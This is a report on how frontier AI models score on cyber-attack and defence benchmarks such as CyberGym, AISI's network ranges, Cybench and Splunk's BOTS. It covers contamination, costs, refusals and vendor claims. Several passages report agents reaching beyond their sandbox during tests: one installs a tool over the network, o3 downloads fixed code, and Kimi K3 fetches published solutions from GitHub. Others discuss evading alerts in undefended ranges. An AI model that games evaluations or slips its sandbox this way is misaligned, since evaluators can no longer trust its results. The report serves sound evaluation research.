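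The researchers used this input to find the change that repaired each flaw. They went through the developers' changes from the day of the repair until they found the one that stopped the crash. This gave them two almost identical versions of the program, one with the flaw and one without. The median repair changed seven lines of code.

GPT-4.1 wrote the task descriptions by rephrasing the developers' notes on each fix. It also discarded notes that were too vague or covered several fixes. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and typically give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause.

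The agent receives this description, the source code of the unrepaired program and a running copy of it. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The agent writes a PoC, submits it, reads the program's output and tries again if the PoC had no effect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

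### Two runs decide the score

The scoring program runs the PoC on both versions, each built with a sanitiser.

| Unrepaired version | Repaired version | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no crash | no crash | failure | the input triggers nothing |
| crash | no crash | success | the input triggers the flaw that the repair removed |
| crash | crash | failure | the input triggers another flaw, or the repair was incomplete |

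In the image viewer example, a file that crashes both versions probably triggers a bug other than the unchecked length. CyberGym gives no partial credit, so the score is a success rate.

This method needs no LLM judge or labelled logs, because the two runs determine the result and the developers' own fix serves as ground truth. An input that makes a program overwrite its own memory does so no matter who sends it, whereas whether a scheduled `at` job is an attack or routine maintenance depends on who created it and why.

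The method works only for flaws that a sanitiser can detect, which are mainly memory errors in programs written in C and C++. A flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices causes no crash, so CyberGym can't include it. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity flaws, but those reports come from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which all maintain large C and C++ programs.

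Failed attempts also don't lower the score, so an agent could submit many useless files and still get full credit if one works. That is reasonable for this task, since a machine checks each file in seconds, but it means that CyberGym has no equivalent of precision.

### Reproducing a described flaw and discovering an unknown one

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At Level 0, the agent gets only the code and has to find a flaw by itself. Level 1, the main test, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 also adds the repair. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9.4% of the tasks at Level 1 and only 3.5% at Level 0, so even 24 words of description more than doubled its success rate.

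A high Level 1 score therefore shows that a model can turn a bug report into a working PoC. Defenders need this skill to confirm that a report is real, and attackers need it to use a published flaw against people who haven't updated. Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is a different skill. Level 0 comes closer to testing it but may understate a model's ability, because an agent that finds a real flaw other than the expected one gets no credit.

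Some of the failures at Level 1 turned out to be discoveries. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 PoCs that also crashed the repaired version. They tried these on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused a crash. After tracing the causes and removing duplicates, they had nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. They also found that the developers' repair was incomplete in 18 cases. For those tasks, they replaced the repaired version with a later one that fully fixed the flaw.

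The researchers then had agents search for new flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which revealed seven new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, which revealed 22. Both models found four of the same flaws, so this search added 25 to the earlier nine, bringing the total to 34. Developers had fixed ten of them by the time the paper appeared.

GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing flaws, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability. Two models are too few to support this, since almost any test that ranked GPT-5 higher would support the same conclusion. However, the 34 flaws are good evidence that agents could already find new flaws in widely used software in 2025.

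### CyberGym scores from 2025 to 2026

The scores below for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 come from the original paper. Those for the other models come from Anthropic and appear together on a web page also titled *CyberGym*. All scores are for Level 1 with one attempt per task.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | 1,507 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 1,507 |
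| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 1,507 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 1,507 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 1,507 |

Companies have since reported higher scores. Sakana AI has published 86.9% for its Fugu-Cyber, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by depthfirst, itself a security company.

Part of this rise may come from better harnesses and longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran their models in OpenHands, an open-source harness for programming agents, with at most 100 steps per task. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. o4-mini solved only about 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when no user was there to answer. Anthropic later reported 74% for Opus 4.6 instead of the original 67%, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the newer score. The model's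 name is the same, so the extra seven points probably come from how Anthropic ran the test.

The 2025 experiments also showed how much chance and the choice of tools affect which tasks an agent solves. With GPT-4.1, four harnesses had similar success rates but reproduced different flaws. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. A company that runs several agents on each task and submits the best result could therefore report a much higher score than one that runs a single agent. This approach is realistic in CyberGym because the company can see from a crash which PoC triggers some flaw, although only a test on the repaired version can confirm that it is the right one.

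### Why scores above 80% are hard to compare

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the 95% interval around a score of 83% is only about two points either way, compared with more than seven for Opus 4.6 on CTI-REALM's 50 tasks. Having more tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for faulty tasks.

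Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions, or about 75 tasks, are too vague to identify the flaw. This is close to the result in the original paper, where people reviewed 300 tasks and found that 96% met the standard. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% as the maximum score, so Mythos Preview's 83.1% would be 87.5% of what is achievable. A score well above 95% would have to come partly from something other than skill, such as luck or memory of the flaws.

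The practical maximum may be lower still. Epoch AI notes that the instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other. Anthropic has reported that the strongest models crash the program in more than 95% of the tasks if any crash counts. A model that does this but scores 83% still crashed the program in most of the tasks it failed. It failed those tasks because it triggered the wrong flaw, which may depend on how it read the instructions.

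depthfirst reports similar problems from its own tests, including limits in the harness and descriptions that don't match the repair. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst has built a test of its own for internal use, so it has some interest in calling CyberGym outdated, but Epoch AI's independent analysis supports the point. Neither criticism applies to the large gaps lower down. The rise from 18% to 83% is far too big for vague descriptions to explain.

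Researchers have responded with harder tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find the flaw, write the PoC and then repair the code, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. depthfirst also wants tests to count false reports per confirmed flaw, which would be close to a precision score for flaw finding.

ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym, has 898 flaws and requires a working exploit. A secret string shows whether the exploit worked, but an LLM judge has to decide whether the agent used the intended flaw, so this harder task relies more on judges than CyberGym does. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4%. This score is better than it looks, because ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow such an exploit in the default setting.

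Even so, new tests quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

### Whether models remember the flaws

The source code, fixes and many of the bug reports behind CyberGym are public, so models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data cutoff.

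| Model | Older flaws | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on flaws they could not have seen. This makes a large effect unlikely for those models. But the comparison rests on only 4 to 11 successes per model, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. For example, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by more than a third on newer flaws, and even that drop was not significant.

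The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat this check on the same tasks for a model whose training data runs past that month. A better check would use new tasks built from flaws that OSS-Fuzz has found since then. Building them should take fairly little work because the process is largely automatic.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine. In OpenAI's results, reported by noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory of the older flaws may account for some of the difference, but the newer ones could also be harder to exploit. The two scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

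An agent could also look up the answer during the test. Wang and colleagues describe one run in which the agent installed a missing tool, which normally requires a network connection. That agent used the tool only to inspect a file, but a stronger agent with the same access could search for the published fix. A company that reports a CyberGym score should therefore state what its agent could reach online and whether anyone checked the transcripts.

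### The two versions of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview also had two versions, which complicates comparisons. Anthropic gave some testers an early version partway through development, then released a stronger one on 7 April 2026 to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

A contributor to the online discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* sorted the published results by model version. AISI's first results and the CTI-REALM score come from the early version, while the CyberGym score appears to come from the April one. Comparing Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym with its 0.685 on CTI-REALM therefore probably means comparing two different models.

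The mix-up led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was no better at attack than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, this was roughly true of the early version. The April version was clearly better at developing exploits, but CyberGym and other saturated tests could show little of the difference.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, including newer ones on which top scores are further from the maximum. On it, the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). CTI-REALM is the only benchmark in the index that explicitly covers defence, so a SOC can learn very little from a model's lead on the index.

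The evidence on discovering flaws is weaker than the evidence on exploiting them. Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported in the software of 21 organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the increase could come from companies searching harder. Older models might also have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received Mythos Preview's findings, only one was a real flaw, which was minor, and four were false.

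### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Breaking into an organisation takes more than finding one flaw, so AISI built its ranges to test whether an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with a planned 32-step attack route, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates a site with industrial control systems.

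AISI reports how often a model finishes a range and the average number of steps it completes. The step count gives partial credit, so it can distinguish between models that never finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April 2026 results for the early version, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the later results.

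| Model | The Last Ones, finished | Average steps (of 32) | Cooling Tower, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, early | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | none |
| Mythos Preview, April | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both had the same true success rate of about 45% on The Last Ones, a difference as large as three successes against six would still appear about a quarter of the time. The April version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is stronger, but that result could be due to chance too. Epoch AI's finding that the April version is stronger is based on much more evidence than these runs.

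The early version's failure on Cooling Tower also shows little about industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the part that the range was designed to test.

The scores also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might get further.

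AISI tracks progress across many tests by estimating the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

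### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker. For its next test, AISI wanted a network with good security practice and no planted route. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, administrators use a dedicated machine, and software on the computers blocks suspicious programs.

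AISI told the agent to gain administrator control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

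A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is based on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be a very large change from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also saw both Astra models form and test hypotheses about unfamiliar systems and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. AISI had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer. Both models succeeded on every attempt, so their results now differ only in time and cost.

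A mistake in the network's configuration made the test easier than AISI had planned by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start. The models still had no account on the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

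*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from AISI's technical report. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users. This could hinder an attacker by leaving fewer ways in, or help by leaving less to search through.

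AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That suits a test of what the models can do, but an ordinary user of the public version would not get the same help.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. The models found their own route through a network that experts had tried to secure, though it is debatable how hardened Zero Energy was, given the missing protection and the extra access. More time or better tools might have taken the models further.

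### What the ranges leave out by not penalising alerts

None of the three ranges had a SOC. In The Last Ones, AISI installed security software configured to raise alerts but not block anything. It counted the alerts but left them out of the score. In a passage from its paper, quoted by a commenter in dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI concedes that a model that completes more steps but sets off many alerts may be a lesser threat.

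Suppose two agents each complete 22 steps of The Last Ones, but the first sets off three alerts and the second sets off 300. They get the same score, although a working SOC would probably stop the second agent early.

Even a small risk of getting caught at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders have a chance *q* of stopping the attacker at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

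P(completes all steps) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

For 32 steps, this is about 72% if *q* is 1%, 19% if *q* is 5%, and 3% if *q* is 10%. Real steps are not independent, since a team that has noticed one suspicious action will watch more closely. The formula still shows that an agent with a perfect record on an undefended range could do very well or very badly against defenders, depending on how noticeable its actions are.

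Agents in these tests also have no reason to avoid setting off alerts. They may choose the quickest approach, so even a count of their alerts might not show how well they could hide if they tried. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, treats evasion as a separate group of tasks, which is one way to measure this skill directly.

The results are still relevant to real organisations, even though the test networks had no defenders. Many organisations have no SOC, and those that do may not read every alert. Dhananjeyan and U cite a SOC that receives up to 134,000 alerts a day, where even 300 extra alerts could go unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. That would give an attentive team time to react, but it might also fit between a Friday evening and a Saturday morning when nobody is on duty.

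In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automatic protection, but no people or AI agents investigated what it found. AISI could already publish the number of alerts and the time of the first one beside each score, so that a SOC could see how long it would have had to stop the attack.

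## The same models on attack and defence: Cybench and Splunk's Boss of the SOC

A model's CyberGym and CTI-REALM scores are a poor guide to whether it is better at attack or defence, because the two tests use different harnesses. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study by Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson and Yaron Singer, runs the same models on both kinds of work in one harness. It tests attack with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and defence with the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS v1), an investigation competition from Splunk, which sells software for searching logs.

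The researchers also limited spending on each model. They conclude that extra spending helps agents with attack puzzles more reliably than with investigations, but only some of their results support this.

The paper doesn't list the researchers' employers, but Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, identifies Kassianik and Singer as researchers at Frontier Security, a US security startup where Singer is also chief executive. Singer previously co-founded the AI security company Robust Intelligence and was a vice president at Cisco, according to Constellation Research's *Yaron Singer*. The researchers tested only other companies' models.

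### The attack puzzles

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions, and the version in this study has 39. In each challenge, a player exploits a flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The tasks include breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

Suppose a website has a download page that returns any file on the server if the visitor enters its path. The agent has to notice this, work out where the flag is stored, fetch the file and submit the flag. A program then checks whether the answer contains the correct flag. An agent can rarely guess a flag, so a correct one normally shows that the exploit worked, much as a crash does in CyberGym.

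The original benchmark can also give partial credit. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that it splits a challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. Kassianik and colleagues counted only the final flag. They gave each agent a command line, Python and three chances to submit, and ran the whole set three times, for 117 attempts per model.

### The investigation questions

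BOTS v1 has been public since 2017. It contains logs from two attacks on a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises. In one, a group called Po1s0n1vy defaces a website. In the other, Cerber ransomware infects the company's computers. The researchers left out a warm-up question, leaving 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total.

An agent scores points on a question only if it eventually answers correctly. Each wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. For example, if a question is worth 500 points and its first two hints deduct 50 each, an agent that answers correctly on the third try scores 400.

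The agent can search the Splunk logs and inspect single events. It can also look things up outside the company, for example by searching the web or checking who registered an internet domain. The researchers filtered out pages that contained solutions to the competition.

Many questions build on earlier ones, in chains of up to five. For 23 of the 31 questions, which carry 85% of the points, the agent receives the correct answers to the earlier questions. This prevents an early mistake from ruining the rest of the investigation, as it could in real work. *Breaking BOTS* (Meyerovich, 2026) calculates that an agent with a 70% chance of getting each step right has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right.

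### How the study counts money

Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and an attempt that went over it counted as failed. The agents did not know about the limit. On Cybench, the cost is what the model's tokens cost. On BOTS, it also includes outside lookups:

| Tool | Price per use | Limit per question |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | $0.005 | 5 |
| Preview of a domain's past owners | $0.0258 | 3, shared with full records |
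| Full record of a domain's past owners | $1.29 | 3, shared with previews |
| VirusTotal (a malware database) | free | 3 |
| Splunk searches, command line, Python | free | none |

This accounting counts the Splunk searches as free, although a real SOC pays for the software, the storage and the time of the analyst who reviews the answer.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for a related measure, the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so an attacker could expect to pay about $224 for a success, which is affordable.

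Kassianik and colleagues also report a cost per solved challenge, but their figures seem to be three times too high. They divide the total cost by the average number of challenges solved in one pass, while the total appears to cover all three passes. Claude Opus 4.8's Cybench run cost $94.58. Spread over the 39 attempts in one pass, that would be $2.43 each, more than the limit allowed, so it must cover all 117 attempts. The cost per solved challenge is then about $1.06 for Opus 4.8 instead of $3.18, and $0.39 for GPT-5.5 instead of $1.16. The same correction applies to every model, so their order doesn't change.

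### Different winners on the two tests

The table shows the main results. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. The two DeepSeek models are Chinese, and anyone can download them.

| Model | Cybench success | Cybench refusals | BOTS points | BOTS tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 81.0% | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | 73.0% | 4,450 |
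| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 83.7% | 1,867 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | 93.9% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 92.1% | 1,567 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | 77.8% | 3,363 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 91.4% | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | 88.4% | 309 |

GPT-5.5 led on attack and Opus 4.8 led on defence, though the defence lead is less certain. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 scored 19.7 points higher than an earlier run of Opus 4.8 (95% interval 9.4 to 30.8). On BOTS, Opus 4.8 scored 12.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 (95% interval 0.9 to 27.4).

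The interval is wide partly because a few questions carry a lot of points. In an average pass, Opus 4.8 missed one question out of 31 and lost 500 points, or about 5% of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol got slightly more questions right than Opus 4.8 (97.8% against 96.8%) but earned fewer points, because it used more hints or missed questions worth more points.

Opus 4.8 made six or seven tool calls per BOTS attempt, compared with about 48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that disciplined tool use helps models investigate. That may be true, but the extra calls could be a result of low skill rather than its cause, because a model that is worse at investigating will also make more searches before it finds the answer or gives up.

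Attack and defence scores mostly rise together across the study's wider set of models, which also includes Kimi K3, Qwen 3.7 Max and six others. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.72 for 14 models, using the later of two runs for each GPT-5.6 model. This excludes Fable 5, which refused every Cybench challenge, and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had a spending limit of only $0.75 there. GPT-5.4 Mini is the clearest exception, with 29.1% on Cybench and 75.2% on BOTS, although it too had a lower spending limit on Cybench. The correlation fits the finding by Berriche and colleagues that one general factor explains most of the differences between models on security tests.

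### What spending past $0.80 bought

To measure the effect of money, the researchers took the finished runs and recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80 per attempt. On Cybench, the calculation is:

success at $0.80 = attempts solved for $0.80 or less ÷ all attempts

The gain on BOTS is the full score minus the score when attempts costing more than $0.80 get no points. Both scores come from the same runs, so differences between models or between separate runs can't affect the gain.

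| Model | Cybench, $0.80 → full | Gain (95% interval) | BOTS, $0.80 → full | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3–29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0–7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3–17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0–6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6–13.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0–9.6) |

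Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained much more from spending above $0.80 on attack (Cybench) than on defence (BOTS), while GPT-5.5 gained more on BOTS. DeepSeek v4 Pro can't be compared because its spending on Cybench was limited to $0.75.

The gains also depend on how much room a model had to improve. Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the BOTS points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points. It gained 2.6 percentage points on BOTS and 18.8 on Cybench, but these gains are much closer as shares of the room left to improve, at 30% and 42%. For GPT-5.5, the shares are almost equal, at 27% on BOTS and 31% on Cybench.

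The price list affects the BOTS figures too. One full record of a domain's past owners costs $1.29, so any attempt that bought one scored zero at $0.80, however little the model cost to run. Some of GPT-5.5's gain on BOTS may therefore reflect the price of a lookup rather than longer reasoning.

DeepSeek v4 Flash provides the strongest evidence for the researchers' conclusion. They ran it on BOTS a second time with the spending limit doubled to $4.20, and its score rose by only 0.9 points, from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval of −4.9 to 6.9. But the model didn't use the extra money, as the second run cost $39.29 in total, less than the $43.50 of the first. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 attempts in the second run, so those attempts probably ran out of messages rather than money. The comparison shows that raising the spending limit didn't help this model, but not what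 the model would have achieved if it had spent twice as much.

### Whether two small tests can support a general claim

Cybench and BOTS v1 differ in much more than whether they test attack or defence. BOTS gives hints, supplies earlier answers and charges for some tools, while Cybench does none of these. Any of these differences could change how much extra spending improves results. The 31 BOTS questions also cover just two attacks on one company, so they are less varied than 31 questions about separate attacks would be. Researchers would need several attack tests and several defence tests, all with similar room for improvement, to separate the effect of defence from the effect of using BOTS in particular.

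Kassianik and colleagues partly accept this. They present the result as a lesson about test design, not a final verdict on whether agents are ready for a SOC. They want to extend the work to the second and third versions of BOTS, which have 51 and 58 questions. The third is set largely in the cloud.

The advice to report scores at a fixed cost is better supported than the general claim. At $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 on Cybench by about 20 points. At $2.10 the gap was 12 points and both models' scores were still rising near the limit, which a score at a single budget would not show.

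Changing the harness can affect the result as much as changing the budget. On BOTS, Meyerovich got 56% from Claude Opus 4.5 with no special instructions and 100% from a redesigned agent that investigated the whole incident before seeing any questions. Results from the study's simple loop may therefore understate what a good defensive product could do.

A high score on either test also doesn't show how well a model would do on harder work. Kimi K3 scored 86.3% on Cybench, almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in its better run. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. On the defensive side, models scored high on BOTS, but no model passed the open hunts run by Chona and colleagues.

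### Answering without seeing the logs

Solutions to a 2017 competition have had years to spread online, so the researchers tested how much the models already knew by asking the questions again without any tools or access to the logs. They did this twice, once with the correct answers to earlier questions and once with the question alone.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers given | With logs and tools |
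|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three models earned at least half of the points without looking at any log records. The most likely explanation is contamination. Some answers, such as the name of a common hacking tool, may be easy to guess, but all strong models should then be able to guess them, and Terra earned only 18.4% while Sol, from the same family, earned 50.5%.

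The control doesn't show whether a model's knowledge came from the logs, the official answers or somebody's account of the competition. A low score doesn't prove that a model never saw the answers either, because the model may have withheld answers it couldn't check. Each figure comes from a single pass over 31 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Subtracting the no-tools score from the full score shows how much of the result memory or guessing can't explain. The difference isn't a measure of the model's real skill, because Opus 4.8 might have found in the logs many of the answers it also remembered. The fairest comparison is with the middle column, since the full test also supplied earlier answers. Access to logs and tools added 68.5 points for Fable 5, but only 19.1 for Opus 4.8 and 18.9 for GPT-5.5.

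Fable 5's 88.4% is therefore better evidence than Opus 4.8's 93.9% for a SOC choosing an investigator. Memory may also help explain why Opus 4.8 needed so few tool calls, since a model that starts with a likely answer only has to confirm it. That explanation is less convincing for Fable 5, which made the fewest calls of all.

Kassianik and colleagues report no such control for Cybench, although its challenges are also public. In 2024, some of the challenges were newer than the training data of almost every model tested, which protected against memorisation, but that protection was gone by 2026. Asking a model for the flags without giving it tools would show whether it had memorised them, but not whether it remembered how to solve the challenges, which would help it just as much.

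A no-tools run also doesn't show whether an agent looks up the answers during the test. NIST found that OpenAI's o3 did this on two of 498 software-repair tasks by downloading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. In August 2026 Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had downloaded a benchmark's published solutions from GitHub during a test of defensive work, as Ticong describes.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

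Companies train their models to refuse some requests that could help an attacker, and also run filters that block a model's output. Cybench counts a refused attempt as a failure, so a very capable model can score close to zero. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tool. Kassianik and colleagues rightly attribute its 0% score to these filters rather than to a lack of ability.

The harness makes the effect stronger because it ends an attempt at the first refusal, while a real user might rephrase the request. It also detects refusals partly by searching for phrases of apology or inability in messages that contain no tool call, so it might count a message as a refusal when the agent only wrote that it could not open a file.

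GPT-5.5 failed seven of its 117 attempts, all by refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts that it didn't refuse, and Terra succeeded in 77 of the 78 it didn't refuse. The refused attempts may have been harder than the rest, so the models might not have solved everything even if they had never refused. But these figures suggest that the strongest models' Cybench scores now depend more on their willingness to attempt the tasks than on their skill.

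The models rarely refused on BOTS. Sol, Terra and Luna never did, and Fable 5 refused in five of 93 attempts. A reader who compared attack and defence scores without accounting for refusals would conclude that Sol was excellent at investigating and almost useless at hacking.

Later in July, the researchers ran the three GPT-5.6 models again, after OpenAI had verified their account at the first tier of a programme called Trusted Verification:

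| Model | Cybench, before | Cybench, after | BOTS, before | BOTS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's Cybench score must have risen mostly because it refused less often. It refused 106 attempts in the first run but at most 15 in the second, since it solved about 102. Verification is the obvious reason, but the researchers don't attribute the change to it alone, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed how it served the models in between. The test logs also don't record whether the account was verified, so only the researchers' notes connect verification to the scores.

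The other results support their caution. Luna did worse on Cybench after verification, and all three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS. They had refused nothing on BOTS before, so refusals can't explain the drop unless verification introduced new ones. Chance could explain part of it. Sol's correct answers fell only from 97.8% to 92.5%, about five attempts out of 93, so much of its loss must come from hints or from a few questions worth many points. But three similar drops suggest a common cause, perhaps in OpenAI's service or in the test setup. Running Opus 4.8 again on the same day would have helped to distinguish between these, because OpenAI's verification could not have affected it.

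Sol's 9.4% score on Cybench is what a customer with an unverified account could have expected in July, because that customer would have met the same refusals. An evaluator judging how dangerous the model could be needs the 87.2% score, or a run with the safeguards switched off, like the one AISI did for the Astra models.

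## A launch claim examined: Sakana AI's Fugu-Cyber

Kassianik and colleagues gave enough detail about budgets and refusals for readers to interpret their scores, but companies launching a product often give much less. On 21 July 2026 Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, launched Fugu-Cyber, a system that coordinates several language models but looks like a single model to the customer. The company's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports success rates of 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM.

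Both scores are believable. But 72.1% is almost certainly not a success rate, and Sakana published too little about its tests to show that Fugu-Cyber beats the best single models.

### Where the comparison figures came from

In the text of its announcement, Sakana gives only its own two scores. The comparison figures are in a chart, which AgentPedia, a website with guides to AI agents, transcribes as follows:

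| Test | Fugu-Cyber | OpenAI's model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 86.9 | 85.6 (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | 83.1 |
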